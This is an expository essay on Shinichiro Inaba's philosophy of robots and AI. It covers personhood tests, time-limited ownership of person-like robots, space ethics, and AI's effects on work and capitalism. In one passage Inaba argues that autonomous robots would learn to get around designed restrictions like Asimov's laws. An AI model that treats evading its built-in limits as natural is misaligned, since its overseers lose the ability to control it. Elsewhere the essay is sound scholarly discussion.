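# Shinichiro Inaba on AI, robots, labor and the human future

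## Inaba's work and his way of reasoning about the future

Shinichiro Inaba (稲葉振一郎, born 1963) is a Japanese social philosopher and a professor in the sociology faculty of Meiji Gakuin University in Tokyo. He writes about robots, artificial intelligence, work, capitalism and the settlement of space. In much of his work, he asks what would happen to property, wage labor and human rights if people came to share the world with thinking machines, or with descendants who no longer resembled them. He uses science fiction to explore that question, alongside economics, physics and moral philosophy.

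### Career and books

According to the author note for Inaba's *AI時代の資本主義の哲学* (2022), he was born in Tokyo and earned his first degree in sociology at Hitotsubashi University. He then studied economics at the University of Tokyo, where he completed the doctoral coursework but left without the degree. He taught economics as an associate professor at Okayama University before joining Meiji Gakuin. His economics background still shows when he discusses a robot with a mind of its own, because he soon asks who would pay to build it.

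Several of his books relate to robots, AI and the human future. The profile *稲葉 振一郎* in KAKEN, Japan's public database of research grants, gives the dates of those published from 2016 to 2021.

- *ナウシカ解読* (*Reading Nausicaä*), 1996: a study of utopia in Hayao Miyazaki's manga, which Inaba later enlarged for a new edition.
- *オタクの遺伝子* (*The Otaku Gene*), 2005: on the science fiction manga of Yuichi Hasegawa.
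- *宇宙倫理学入門* (*Introduction to Space Ethics*), 2016: on which kinds of space settlement present-day liberal ethics could permit, the guiding question that Ohba's review *稲葉振一郎著『宇宙倫理学入門』* (2018) quotes from the book.
- *銀河帝国は必要か？* (*Do We Need a Galactic Empire?*), 2019: on robots and the future of humanity, by way of Isaac Asimov's fiction.
- *AI時代の労働の哲学* (*The Philosophy of Labor in the Age of AI*), 2019: on what AI does to work.
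- *社会倫理学講義* (*Lectures on Social Ethics*), 2021: a university textbook.
- *AI時代の資本主義の哲学* (*The Philosophy of Capitalism in the Age of AI*), 2022: on how to define capitalism now.

The textbook is the least speculative of these. In a preface that its publisher, Yuhikaku, has put online, Inaba admits that "social" in the title means little more than that he gave the lectures in a sociology department. He wrote the book mainly for students who will go into business or public service.

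He also co-edited *人工知能と人間・社会* (*Artificial Intelligence, Humans and Society*, 2020), and a volume of his dialogues appeared as *宇宙・動物・資本主義* (*Space, Animals, Capitalism*). Some of his writing is only online. He has written for the web magazine Synodos and keeps a blog on the Japanese service Hatena. The last slide of his 2015 lecture *宇宙倫理学の試み*, for students at Kochi University of Technology, links to the blog for a mock lesson on robot ethics from November 2013.

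### The Kyoto space ethics group

Space ethics is a young branch of applied ethics that studies the moral problems of human activity beyond Earth. In Japan it developed around an interdisciplinary space research unit that Kyoto University set up in 2008. *宇宙倫理学の現状と展望*, by Kureha, Iseda and colleagues, gives an insider's account of this history, and Inaba is one of its nine co-authors. The astronomer Hiroaki Isobe recruited two ethicists, Masahiko Mizutani and Tetsuji Iseda. Mizutani recalls that he first took the field's name for a joke, and that he later boasted in a lecture that he and Iseda were among its top five researchers in the world. By November 2015 the group had thirteen members, including a specialist in international security.

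They had expected to find a large foreign literature and import it, as Japanese applied ethicists usually had, but they found very little and decided to outline the field themselves. They divided its problems into "near" ones, such as orbital debris, military satellites and rocket accidents, and "far" ones, such as contact with alien intelligence or changes in humanity once people live away from Earth.

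Inaba worked mostly on questions about the distant future. He spoke on the ethics of space settlement at the unit's symposium in January 2015, and the group's report summarizes his research. He argues there that settlers on distant asteroids might diverge from the rest of humanity physically as well as culturally. He then asks what sort of society would want that. His provisional answer is a society where, for reasons unconnected with space, some people have already altered their bodies or robots already act on their own will.

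A grant of 2.4 million yen supported the work from 2016 to 2018, with Inaba as one of eleven co-investigators. The project's final report, *人類の宇宙進出に伴う宇宙倫理学確立のための基礎研究* (Kanzaki, 2019), lists as its main result *宇宙倫理学* (*Space Ethics*), a 304-page collection edited by Iseda, Kanzaki and Kureha. Kyoto University's publication records date the book to December 2018 (Iseda, *Cosmic Ethics*, 2018). The report also counts Inaba's own *Introduction to Space Ethics* among the project's results. Inaba was also a co-investigator on a second space project, which Kureha led from 2018 to 2022.

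### Why exact prediction fails

Inaba set out his method in his 2014 paper *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点* ("The Intersection of Space Ethics, Robot Ethics and Human Enhancement Ethics"), which grew out of two talks he gave in Kyoto in September and December 2013. He begins by asking why predicting the future has never become an ordinary scientific task.

Scientists often treat a piece of the world as a dynamic system. They choose the quantities that matter, write equations for how each one changes given the state of the rest, measure their current values, and solve for the path. In symbols, a state x follows dx/dt = f(x) from a known starting point x(0). Few such equations have exact solutions, but Inaba sets that problem aside. He objects to how x, the list of variables, is treated as fixed. In living things and in societies, new elements appear partway through. Some are really new,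 and others were there all along but were left out because they were too small. Either way, the list grows while the process runs, so a model that started with n variables comes to need n + 1.

To use an example that is not Inaba's, a planner in 1880 who wanted to forecast city traffic could have modeled horses, trams, rents and population. Better data on all four would not have helped the planner account for the motor car, because the model did not include it.

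A modeler can work around the problem by adding a hidden variable that switches on new variables at the right moment. Inaba calls this a fixed match (八百長). The modeler has to know in advance which new variables will appear, so the method can explain the past but can't predict the future.

Inaba's argument is a little hasty here. Economists do have models in which the number of products keeps growing. The best known is Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth through invention. Such models yield forecasts of a sort, for example of a growth rate, by treating all inventions as interchangeable. But Inaba's conclusion still holds in a narrower form, because these models can't predict what the next invention will be, which is what matters to someone wondering whether future robots will be appliances or persons.

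Inaba proposes roughly surveying the range of directions the future could take, instead of calculating its path. He calls this range the space of possibilities (可能性の空間). In practice, the survey means working out which factors might matter. He regards trying to compute exactly how they will interact as wasted effort.

### What fiction is for

Inaba concedes that most people want to know which future will actually happen, rather than read a survey of possible ones. Neither science nor fiction can tell them that, but a novelist can pick one interesting possibility and describe it so that readers feel what ordinary life would be like in it.

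Brian David Johnson, a futurist who worked at Intel, calls this use of stories "science fiction prototyping". His 2011 book of that name is about writing stories around a technology still in development, to see how people might live with it. Inaba borrows the term in a single sentence. It suits his purpose because engineers build a prototype to find out what they have overlooked, without expecting the finished product to look exactly like it. But Johnson's stories are meant to help develop a product, while Inaba reads novels and manga that other people wrote for their own reasons.

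Inaba thinks it is basically fruitless to read such work as straightforward forecasting. A story has to settle hundreds of details that a survey can leave open, and the real future would have to match all of them for the forecast to be right. His short history of the genre supports the point. In the mid-twentieth century, stories about humanity's successors typically featured mutants with telepathy or telekinesis. Inaba traces these to popular Darwinism and the spiritualist craze of the late nineteenth century, with fear of nuclear war and, later, race as a metaphor added. He calls the mixture largely accidental. Anyone who took these stories for forecasts would have learned about their writers' preoccupations rather than the future.

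A vivid story about one imagined world can also make readers aware of the range of possible worlds around it. Inaba thinks science has the comparative advantage in examining that range. In his lecture at Kochi, he starts from *PLUTO*, Naoki Urasawa's retelling of an *Astro Boy* story, and asks why even its giant combat robots keep a second, human-looking body for everyday life. He reasons that a mind like ours probably develops only through contact with others, and that such contact is easier for a machine that looks human. Yet a robot that can do only what humans do is hardly worth building, so having two bodies solves the problem. He then asks why people wouldn't use remote control or a modified human instead. Those alternatives would fail only for jobs too distant to steer from Earth and too fast for a human nervous system, so his question about the comic leads to one about deep space.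 In the 2014 paper he remarks that he cannot tell how far Urasawa and his co-author had thought any of this through, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Inaba comes closest to mapping the range of possible futures when he compares two Greg Egan novels, *Permutation City* and *Diaspora*. Both describe people who live as software. In the first, they barely get by on the income from money they owned before death, while in the second they are self-sufficient. Inaba attributes the difference to speed, since the software people in *Permutation City* run too slowly to sell their work. He then considers an intermediate case that neither novel covers, in which they run fast enough to trade with everyone else.

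### The liberal premise

There are far too many possible futures to explore them all, so Inaba narrows them with an assumption that he makes explicit only near the end of the paper. He assumes that the economy will still center on free markets and that the rule of law will hold, probably along with some pluralist form of liberal democracy. He also assumes that the leading political ideal will still be equal basic rights for everyone, with liberty at their core.

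Inaba uses this premise in two ways. It is his moral standard, because he wants to know which futures people with present-day liberal convictions could accept, even if they would not exactly welcome them. It is also his prediction, because he expects a civilization of markets and law to last, and liberal ideals to remain influential, however far space travel, robotics or the alteration of human bodies may go.

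Because Inaba assumes that people go into space by choice, he leaves aside evacuation from a ruined Earth, though he still considers settlers who leave early as insurance against a later catastrophe. He also excludes forced transport and forced labor, and so any settlement modeled on the slave trade. The premise rules out some kinds of planning too. Inaba thinks a society already full of robots and altered humans would find it much cheaper to settle space, because more of its members would volunteer. But a government that set out to create such a society in order to settle space would have its priorities backwards, and he says a liberal cannot support that. He has no objection if the society develops on its own.

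He concedes that the premise does not describe the present very well. He notes that forced labor still exists and could return in places like an isolated outpost far from any inspector.

### How far a vivid story can mislead

The obvious worry about reasoning this way is that vivid detail often makes a scenario easier to believe, even though each added detail makes it less likely, because more things have to come true together. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations. Another judged the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone.

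Inaba's rule against reading fiction as forecast addresses the crudest form of the mistake, but it does less about the subtler way fiction can limit which possibilities a person thinks to examine. Someone applying his method in 1950 would have found telepathic mutants in the fiction of the day, and J. W. Campbell Jr., the American editor who did most to demand scientific realism from his writers, took psychic powers seriously. Checking the science carefully might have ruled out telepathy, but it would not have revealed what the writers had failed to imagine. Inaba's own argument about missing variables applies here too, since nobody can draw the full space of possibilities without knowing its dimensions. Fiction is a decent source of candidates for what is missing, but it favors possibilities that make good stories.

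The 2014 paper leans somewhat in this direction, though Inaba partly corrects for it. Near the end, he warns that the robot he has been discussing, one that people cannot help treating as a person, is an extreme and idealized case. He expects most autonomous robots to be more like sheepdogs, and adds that how to treat those may be the harder ethical problem. This conclusion suggests that he was not carried away by *PLUTO*. Still, the paper spends nearly twenty pages on person-like robots and only about two on sheepdog-like ones.

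## Robots as tools, animals or persons: arguments from law and ethics

In his 2014 paper, Inaba divides robots into tools, animal-like robots and person-like robots, and applies to each class a treatment already found in law or everyday morality. A tool is a machine that extends the human body or only runs a fixed program. Its owner may treat it as a thing, and the main legal question is product liability, meaning who pays when a machine does harm. An animal-like robot, with roughly the autonomy of a pet or a working animal such as a sheepdog, deserves protection from abuse and some care for its welfare, but it has no rights in the strict sense. A person-like robot has the same rights as a human being.

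Inaba argues, in a single parenthesis, that the intermediate robot has no rights because nobody can hold it responsible. That reason is not enough, since nobody holds a newborn baby responsible for anything either, and babies have rights, which a guardian exercises for them. His conclusion may still be right for a machine with a sheepdog's abilities, but it needs a better argument.

The law already recognizes companies as persons. Inaba puts them aside because a company can sign a contract only through the humans who act for it. An animal would also need human representatives if a legislature made it a legal person, whereas a person-like robot would act for itself.

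### When a machine counts as a person

Inaba sees no reason in principle why engineers couldn't build such a robot, though he doesn't try to settle whether they could. His test of success is whether people find that they cannot help treating the finished machine as a person. If so, they may regard it as about as intelligent and free as a human. He later adds that it makes no difference whether the robot "really" has a mind, so long as it behaves in every visible way as if it did.

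Other philosophers have since taken a similar approach. Inohara (2022), in the survey *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論*, describes how the debate began with whether robots could bear responsibility and later turned to what people might owe them. Writers who take what Inohara calls the relational approach avoid looking for facts about a robot's sentience or consciousness, because the search seems unlikely to succeed. Inaba's test has the same advantage, but it relies on people's reactions, which can be wrong. Slaveholders treated human beings as property for centuries, so a machine could be a person and still fail the test.

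People can err in the other direction too, but the psychologist Fumiaki Taka's affection for his pet robot may not be an example. In *「かわいい」は造れる* (2026), Taka writes about Nochiu, a robot 43 centimeters tall with big eyes and a warm, soft surface, which has been in his home since the summer of 2020. He calls it an irreplaceable member of the household and dotes on it like a child. He also agrees with the cynics that it is an artifact, unlike a human being born into a world of chance, and says this is why he is free to love it as much as he likes.

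Someone can love a robot as they would a child without regarding it as a person. Inaba's test works better if "treating as a person" means something narrower than affection, such as arguing with the robot, blaming it, or treating its refusal as a real refusal. That reading also fits his description of the person-like robot, which has its own judgment and can go against its owner's wishes.

### The slavery dilemma

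Inaba asks why anyone would want such a robot before he asks what rights it would have. The AI lecture in his 2021 textbook also covers the reasons for making artificial people before their rights. In his Kochi lecture, he cites the engineer Shigeo Hirose's view that a fully autonomous robot is an impractical luxury, because there are plenty of humans and they already do human jobs efficiently. Inaba accepts that researchers would learn a great deal from building a few prototypes, which they would raise with care while society shared the cost. In his view, the problems begin when such robots become products.

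Anyone who owns a person-like robot is a slaveholder, whether they bought it or manufactured it. A manufacturer who gives up ownership as soon as the robot is finished violates no one's rights, but can't recover the cost and so has no reason to build it. Inaba doesn't accept usefulness as an excuse. Interstellar exploration might create a demand for such robots, but that wouldn't entitle anyone to make a person for a purpose and then force that person to carry it out.

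An owner cannot simply buy an obedient model either. People would buy an autonomous robot to hand over complicated work and stop supervising it, and a machine with enough judgment for that can also refuse or run away. Designers could build in restrictions like Asimov's laws, but the robot keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Inaba expects it to find ways around them, much as humans, who cannot fly like birds, got around that limit by building aircraft.

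### Time-limited ownership

Inaba's solution starts from children. People have them for future income and support, to pass on a family business, or simply to love them. Parents may hope that a child will take over the business and may steer the child toward it, but under modern ideas of human rights they are not allowed to insist. Inaba admits that people honor this partly as a public ideal, but they haven't stopped having children because of it.

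He therefore proposes that a maker or buyer may hold a person-like robot for a limited time, on condition that it later goes free. He compares its position to that of a freed slave or an indentured servant, who is bound to work for a master for a set period. Once the owner has recovered the investment, the robot can ask for release, and the owner should agree if it can live independently. The two can then agree on an ordinary employment contract if both want to continue. Inaba credits the scheme to *The Otaku Gene*, his book on Yuichi Hasegawa's manga, published in 2005, years before he took up space ethics.

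The comparisons don't fit together as well as Inaba suggests. A child never agreed to be born, but parents cannot make the child work off the cost of its upbringing. An indentured servant must work off a debt, but normally signed for it. The robot must repay a debt it never agreed to, which makes it worse off than either. Inaba's appendix also uses the term "debt slave" (債務奴隷), which seems the most accurate of his comparisons, since his proposal limits how long slavery lasts but doesn't quite abolish it.

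### Who keeps the accounts

Inaba gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a robot costs 10 million yen, the owner charges 5% interest a year, and the robot earns 2 million yen a year after expenses. At the end of the first year the debt has grown to 10.5 million and the earnings bring it down to 8.5 million. After the second year it is 6.925 million. In general, with price P, interest rate r and net yearly earnings E, the robot pays off its debt after

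n = −ln(1 − rP/E) / ln(1 + r) years.

| Net earnings per year | Time until free |
|---|---|
| 2 million yen | 5.9 years |
| 1 million yen | 14.2 years |
| 0.6 million yen | 36.7 years |
| 0.5 million yen | never |

In the last row, the robot earns just enough to pay the interest, so the debt stays at 10 million forever. If the owner could recover the price but not interest, the same robot would be free in twenty years. Inaba speaks of recovering the investment and doesn't say whether that includes interest.

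Much therefore depends on who keeps the accounts, which Inaba doesn't discuss. An owner could keep a robot that earns 2 million yen a year by charging it another 1.5 million for repairs, storage and upgrades. If the robot works in the owner's own business, the owner also decides what its labor is worth. Creditors have used the same tricks on human debtors. A 1956 United Nations convention on practices similar to slavery treats a debtor's service as debt bondage if its fair value doesn't go toward the debt, or if its length and nature have no defined limits. To avoid this, time-limited ownership would need a maximum term and an outside auditor to check that the robot's work is credited at fair value. Inaba's main text mentions a time limit, but his appendix ties release to recovery of the investment. If the robot earns little, the owner bears the loss under a fixed term, while the robot bears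 it under the appendix's rule.

Roman law suggests one way to keep accurate accounts for a robot. Izumo (2019), in *デジタル特有財産に関する一考察*, takes up the Italian jurist Ugo Pagallo's idea of a "digital peculium". A peculium was a fund that a Roman master owned but let a slave manage. Izumo would attach a fixed sum to an autonomous machine, such as one that orders household goods, and cap the owner's liability at that amount. The machine would gain no legal status, and the arrangement would mainly help owners and the people who trade with them. But some Roman slaves bought their freedom with their peculium, and a robot's separate fund could also record how much of its price it had paid back.

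Inaba doesn't expect the arrangement to run smoothly. He says owners' goodwill won't be enough, and robots will have to claim their rights clearly. Even with the rules in place, he predicts more strain in the normal cases and many cases of abuse, far crueler than what masters did to slaves and servants or what adults have done to children. He doesn't explain why the abuse would be crueler. One possible reason is that an owner could repair the damage or erase the robot's memory of it, leaving the robot with nothing to complain about.

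### Robots designed to want their work

A manufacturer could also prevent complaints by building a robot that loves its job. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), the American philosopher Steve Petersen argues that it is permissible to design robots of human-level intelligence to want to serve human ends, and to use their unpaid labor. A robot that loves laundry gets what it wants by doing laundry. The usual objection is that the same argument would allow people to engineer eager human servants. Petersen replies that few moral theories can easily explain why even that would be wrong, and that the available explanations don't apply to robots.

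Inaba, by contrast, thinks that making a robot for a particular purpose raises almost the same moral problem as altering a human for one. Surgically altering an adult requires informed consent. Altering someone before birth is much harder to justify, if it can be justified at all, and designing a robot is closer to this case because there is nobody to ask. He still requires the finished robot's consent to the work, and says that its pay belongs in the budget. In the Kochi lecture, he adds that a robot built solely for one mission has not freely chosen how to live. A human may volunteer for a suicidal mission, but nobody may simply send the robot on one. He grants that taking more care over robots than over people is paradoxical, and explains that a robot is under its makers' guardianship, as a child is under its parents'.

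Petersen's side can reasonably reply that nobody chooses their first desires. A baker's daughter who grows up loving bread didn't choose to, and Inaba allows her parents to encourage it. He needs to distinguish encouraging a desire from installing one, but he doesn't. The difference might be whether later experience can change the desire. The daughter meets people in other trades and may leave the bakery. Inaba thinks robots keep learning too, so a robot designed to love laundry might stop loving it, and would then need a way to leave that work.

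Until it fades, though, two of Inaba's protections have no effect. He offers release on request, but this robot never requests it. He also describes pay as the cost of motivating a robot, and this one needs no motivation, so its proper wage is zero. To defend his position against Petersen, Inaba would have to say that the robot is owed wages even if it would work for free, and that someone other than its owner must offer it release from time to time.

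### Human form and company

Inaba argues that robots should look human because of who they would live among. A robot built for extreme work will have few others of its own kind, so its companions will mostly be humans and other sorts of robot. Humans built all these robots and set the customs of the world they share, so the robot has to get along in ordinary language and even in gestures. Inaba concludes that giving a human-level mind to a machine with a strange body would be a serious wrong, and in the Kochi lecture he says such a machine would become a "monster".

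The combat robots in *PLUTO* avoid this fate because they have human-looking bodies for everyday life, and even a park maintenance robot has one. Inaba points out that real military robots look nothing like people and don't need to, because they have no selves to look after.

The language models of 2025 and 2026 are an awkward case for this argument. Developers trained them mainly on text, then refined them with human feedback and practice tasks. They have no human-shaped body and had no childhood among other people, yet they converse fluently on almost any subject. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Inaba doesn't say whose reactions count or how many people must share them, so it is unclear whether this meets his test of personhood.

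Language models weaken the argument about form. Inaba's 2014 paper treats "no intelligence without a body" as a finding of recent cognitive science and robotics, but as a claim about intelligence it now looks doubtful. His claim that a robot needs company to become a person holds up better, because the models' training text consists largely of people talking to and about one another, so the models did learn from society, though indirectly. Inaba could answer that a robot also needs a social life to remain a person, and that talking to millions of strangers in separate conversations is a poor substitute. But the human shape has lost much of its importance, because a chat window can do most of what the everyday bodies do in *PLUTO* for a machine that works somewhere else.

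Software would also complicate time-limited ownership. Thousands of copies of one model can run at once, and they share a single development cost. Inaba's rule doesn't specify whether a copy that earns its share of that cost goes free or has to wait for the rest.

### Robots like sheepdogs

Inaba expects these problems to stay rare because manufacturers will mostly avoid them. People who want another person in their lives can have a child, and he thinks even those who cannot would rather adopt than buy a robot. For work, a robot with as much autonomy as a sheepdog will usually be enough. It can act without constant instructions, but it can't represent its owner in a contract or be held responsible for an accident.

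Once people accept that a robot is a person, they know broadly how to treat it, because they know how to treat one another. They have no such model for a sheepdog-like robot, and rights and duties cannot be the central ideas there. Inaba suggests virtue ethics, which focuses on what a good keeper is like. Its key concepts would be care and training (調教, the word for training animals).

He traces the difficulty to modern law. Older societies ranked humans and also had places for gods, livestock and crops. Modern law made all humans equal and classed everything else as things, either owned or ownerless, with no moral claim of their own. A sheepdog-like robot fits neither category well. Neither do animals, and lawyers have already begun to make exceptions for them. Since 1990, animals have not been things under the German civil code, though the rules for things still apply to them unless a special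 law provides otherwise. Okamoto's *AIへの法人格付与に関する私法上の覚書* (2020) approaches legal personality for AI through this debate, considering animals first as things, then as "special things" and finally as legal persons.

Nagashima (2021), in *ロボットの保護・利用に関する法・倫理・政策*, uses Japan's animal protection law as a guide for regulating conversational robots. The law sets rules for each category of animal, which Nagashima thinks helps the public accept animals as part of society. Nagashima proposes separate rules for robots in research, in trials that collect data, and in everyday use. This is more practical than Inaba's suggestion, since an inspector can check whether a laboratory followed a rule but not whether its staff were caring. But such rules don't explain why anyone should be kind to a robot. The main reason to be kind to dogs is that they suffer, but a sheepdog-like robot may feel nothing. Virtue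 ethics can still provide a reason, because someone who enjoys kicking a whimpering robot is forming a bad habit whether or not the robot feels anything.

Care and training would also have to adapt as robots change. Robots sold as the equivalent of sheepdogs will go on learning, and some might learn enough to pass Inaba's test of personhood. Their owners would probably notice first, and would have a financial reason to keep quiet.

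## AI, jobs and capitalism: arguments from economics

A robot that someone owns is capital, like a truck or a lathe, and its earnings go to the owner as profit. If the owner frees it under Inaba's scheme of time-limited ownership and then hires it back for the same job, it becomes a worker and its earnings become wages. Economists usually treat labor and capital as separate inputs, so a machine that can change from one to the other doesn't fit neatly into this division. Inaba writes about work in his 2019 book, *The Philosophy of Labor in the Age of AI*, and about capitalism in his 2022 book.

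### Three ways to sell work

Inaba starts the 2019 book with labor rather than AI. The first chapter covers the modern idea of labor in Adam Smith, Hegel, Marx and Locke, and the second covers employment. The chapter headings show his topics, but few of them reveal his conclusions.

Two of the headings list the contracts under which one person can work for another in Japanese civil law. In employment (雇用), the worker promises labor and the employer directs it. In a contract for work (請負), the contractor promises a finished result, such as a repaired roof. In mandate (委任), the client entrusts a matter to someone else's judgment, such as a lawyer's. Another heading is on risk and labor, and these contracts divide risk differently. If rain delays a roof repair for a week, a contractor loses a week's income, while an employee on a monthly salary does not.

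The type of contract also affects who gains from a better tool. Suppose new software halves the time it takes to translate a manual (the example is not Inaba's). A freelancer who charges by the manual keeps the time saved, at least until rivals with the same software push the price down. A salaried translator earns the same as before, and the employer gets twice as many manuals.

### Old machines and new ones

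The National Diet Library's catalog summary describes the fear that AI will take people's jobs as part of the "old and new problem" of technology taking jobs. Inaba's third chapter covers the economics of mechanization, including imperfect labor markets and the difference between physical and human capital.

The standard reason for optimism is that labor-saving machines may also increase the number of units people buy. Employment in an industry equals its output multiplied by the labor needed per unit. The economist James Bessen found that American weavers in the nineteenth century came to need about 98% less labor per yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because cheaper cloth sold in far greater quantities. Once people had all the cloth they wanted, further automation reduced the number of jobs, and textile workers had to find work elsewhere.

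Inaba also has a heading on skill-biased technical change, the idea that new technology raises demand for educated workers and lowers it for others. Economists have used it to explain why American graduates' wages grew faster than other workers' from the 1980s on. It suggests training as a remedy, but training only works if people learn skills that machines will lack for some years.

Most economists expect unemployment from AI to be local and temporary, as it was in the first industrial revolution. In *AI失業は深刻化するか？* ("Will AI Unemployment Become Serious?"), the economist Tomohiro Inoue (2025) argues that AI differs from earlier machines because it becomes more like humans as it advances, whereas a steam engine never does, however much engineers improve it. Optimists need to answer this argument because displaced weavers could move to jobs that looms couldn't do, but if AI can learn the next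 job as quickly as a displaced worker can, that worker may have nowhere to go.

Evidence from late 2026 gives some support to both sides. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video animation, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3%. Goldman Sachs counts layoffs that companies attribute to AI, and found 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out graduates who are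 never hired and freelancers who stop getting commissions, the group whose work the index samples. Companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The layoffs so far fit Inaba's old problem, but AI has improved faster, and at more kinds of work, than looms did.

### Alienation and know-how

AI can also make a job worse without abolishing it. Inaba's fourth chapter returns to alienation, Marx's term for what happens to workers when their product belongs to someone else and they have no say in how they make it. The first chapter's headings indicate that he sees several layers in the idea.

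Satomi Mikamoto (2021), an economist at Rikkyo University, applies Marx's account of machinery to AI in *AIの導入による労働過程の変質とマルクスの「実質的包摂」*. According to Marx, capitalists at first merely give orders, and workers keep working in their old way because they alone know how to do the job. Later the capitalists take over that knowledge and redesign the work around it. The American Marxist Harry Braverman called the result a separation of conception from execution, in which managers plan the work and workers carry it out. Mikamoto thinks AI continues this process.

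Mikamoto's examples come from Japanese newspapers and trade publications. In one call center, software turns the customer's question into text, finds an answer and shows it to the operator, who reads it out. The frozen-food company Nichirei Foods used to rely on experienced planners to assign its factory staff. An AI system now proposes the assignments in a tenth of the time. At a steelmaker, engineers used to interview skilled workers to find out how they planned production, but the interviews never captured everything the workers knew. Software now learns from records of past plans, so the workers hand over their knowledge just by doing their jobs. Mikamoto considers this the most important change, because managers no longer need the workers' cooperation.

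Lawyers fared better in her examples. In one contract-checking test, AI took 26 seconds and got 94% right, while twenty experienced lawyers averaged 92 minutes and 85%. The lawyers still decided what to do with the results. Mikamoto concludes that the same technology can leave workers in one occupation in control of their work and turn those in another into messengers. Her evidence is thin because much of it comes from companies describing their own products. She also assumes that AI works only within a task that humans have already defined. AI agents now plan and carry out whole projects, so lawyers may not keep that control for long.

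Inaba seems less hostile to impersonal systems. In a heading in his fourth chapter, he asks whether reification is really so bad (物象化はそう悪くもない？). Reification, in the Marxist sense, means that relations between people take the form of relations between things, as when a shopper buys bread at a marked price without knowing the baker. One argument in its favor is that the shopper doesn't have to be on good terms with the baker. Similarly, software that assigns shifts by a fixed rule could protect workers from a supervisor's favoritism. Mikamoto is skeptical of claims that AI makes personnel decisions objective. The protection would be worth little unless workers could find out the rule and challenge it.

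### Persons, things and status

Inaba calls his fifth chapter "So What Is the Problem?" (では何が問題なのか？). Since it follows the chapters on employment and alienation, he presumably thinks neither is the deepest difficulty. The chapter's first heading is the breakdown of the division between persons and things, which he discussed in 2014. A later heading pairs AI with the status system (身分制), a society of fixed ranks.

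Status matters to a book on labor because the modern labor market depends on having got rid of it. In 1861 the English jurist Henry Maine described the development of law as a movement from status to contract. A serf owed work by birth, while an employee owes it under an agreement between legal equals. A robot with a sheepdog's autonomy can't make such an agreement, so its place at work would depend on what it is. The book's headings don't show whether Inaba fears that humans would also acquire ranks again, though a worker who obeys a machine all day might well feel that this had already happened.

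### Capitalism without wage labor

In the epilogue of his 2019 book, Inaba asks what capitalism is, a question he takes up at length in his 2022 book. Kodansha, which published both, advertises the 2022 book as an update to the definition of capitalism, but its summary doesn't give the new definition.

Whether AI would end capitalism depends on how capitalism is defined. Marx defined it partly by wage labor, in which some people own the factories and the rest, who have only their ability to work, must sell it. If AI did all the work, there would be capital but no wage laborers, so capitalism in this sense would be over. Another common definition requires only private property, markets and investment for profit, and under it the same economy would still be capitalist. Inaba's liberal premise fits the second definition better, because it includes markets but not wages.

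Person-like robots complicate both definitions. As long as someone owns them, they are slaves, and Marx distinguished slavery from wage labor. Freeing them would bring back wage labor, with machines as the workers.

### Software people who need to earn a living

In the appendix to his 2014 paper, Inaba looks more closely at the economics of Egan's *Permutation City*. Its software people, or "Copies", spend the income from their funds on the computing that keeps them running. Living people control the computers and use them for their own purposes, so the Copies get what is left. When computing becomes expensive, an ordinary Copy has to slow itself down, give up some of its senses or stop running for a while. Even the richest run at less than a tenth of human speed.

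Inaba writes that if the Copies ran at human speed or faster, they would have a comparative advantage in some fields and could trade with the physical world. A party has a comparative advantage in producing a good if it gives up less of other goods to make it than its trading partners would, even if it is worse at producing everything.

By that definition, slow Copies would nearly always have a comparative advantage in something already. Their problem is that they earn less than they cost to run. In a hypothetical case, a Copy running at a tenth of human speed experiences 2.4 hours of its own time each day. If it worked all of them at 3,000 yen an hour, it would earn 7,200 yen. If its computing cost 20,000 yen a day, it would still need a fund to cover the remaining 12,800 yen.

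Inaba imagines an intermediate world in which faster software people depend on humans and physical robots to build and maintain the computers. In exchange, the software people do information work or operate robots in dangerous places. Inaba wonders whether the dangerous work would be better done by minds that borrow a body for a shift or by robots with permanent bodies. He says the answer depends on technical details that nobody can specify yet.

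Inaba also suggests that software people could provide entertainment by running a virtual theme park for human visitors and playing its characters, as they do in the novelist Hirotaka Tobi's series *廃園の天使*. He observes that Tobi deals with sex and violence, which Egan largely ignores, but he doesn't pursue the subject. It matters for the economics because a character who can't leave the park isn't trading with anyone. The mutual dependence Inaba hopes for requires software people who can turn down work and still pay for their computing.

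Speed might not make them secure either. The American economist Robin Hanson examined a similar world in *The Age of Em* (2016), two years after Inaba's paper. Companies in that world can copy a skilled software worker as often as they like, so Hanson expects copies to compete until wages fall close to the cost of running one. Most humans in his scenario no longer work, and they live on investments if they have any. Inaba's software people are therefore best off while there are few of them, or while something prevents unlimited copying.

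### What natural persons could still sell

At the end of the paper, Inaba considers the possibility that robots and software people may come to outnumber natural persons and outdo them at everything. He points out that natural persons would still have a comparative advantage in something and asks what it would be, but he doesn't answer the question.

An invented example helps to explain what is at stake. Suppose an AI and a human can each write reports or cook meals.

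| | Reports per hour | Meals per hour | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI is better at both jobs. But in the time it takes to cook one meal, the AI could write two reports, while the human could write only a fifth of a report, so the human has the comparative advantage in cooking. If the supply of AI hours is fixed, both gain whenever a meal trades for more than 0.2 reports and less than 2. If a meal trades for one report, the human can cook for an hour and exchange the five meals for five reports, instead of spending the hour writing one. The AI spends three minutes writing those five reports, and would have needed six minutes to cook the meals itself.

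Now suppose that anyone can add AI hours without limit at 100 yen each. An AI report then costs 1 yen and an AI meal 2 yen. Nobody will pay the human more than 2 yen for a meal, so the human's hour is worth at most 10 yen. The wage is this low even though the human now gets the best rate in the whole range, two reports per meal. In general, if an AI hour costs c, and the AI makes a units of some good in an hour while the human makes h, the human can earn at most c × h/a per hour by making that good. The human's wage cannot exceed the highest such figure among all the goods.

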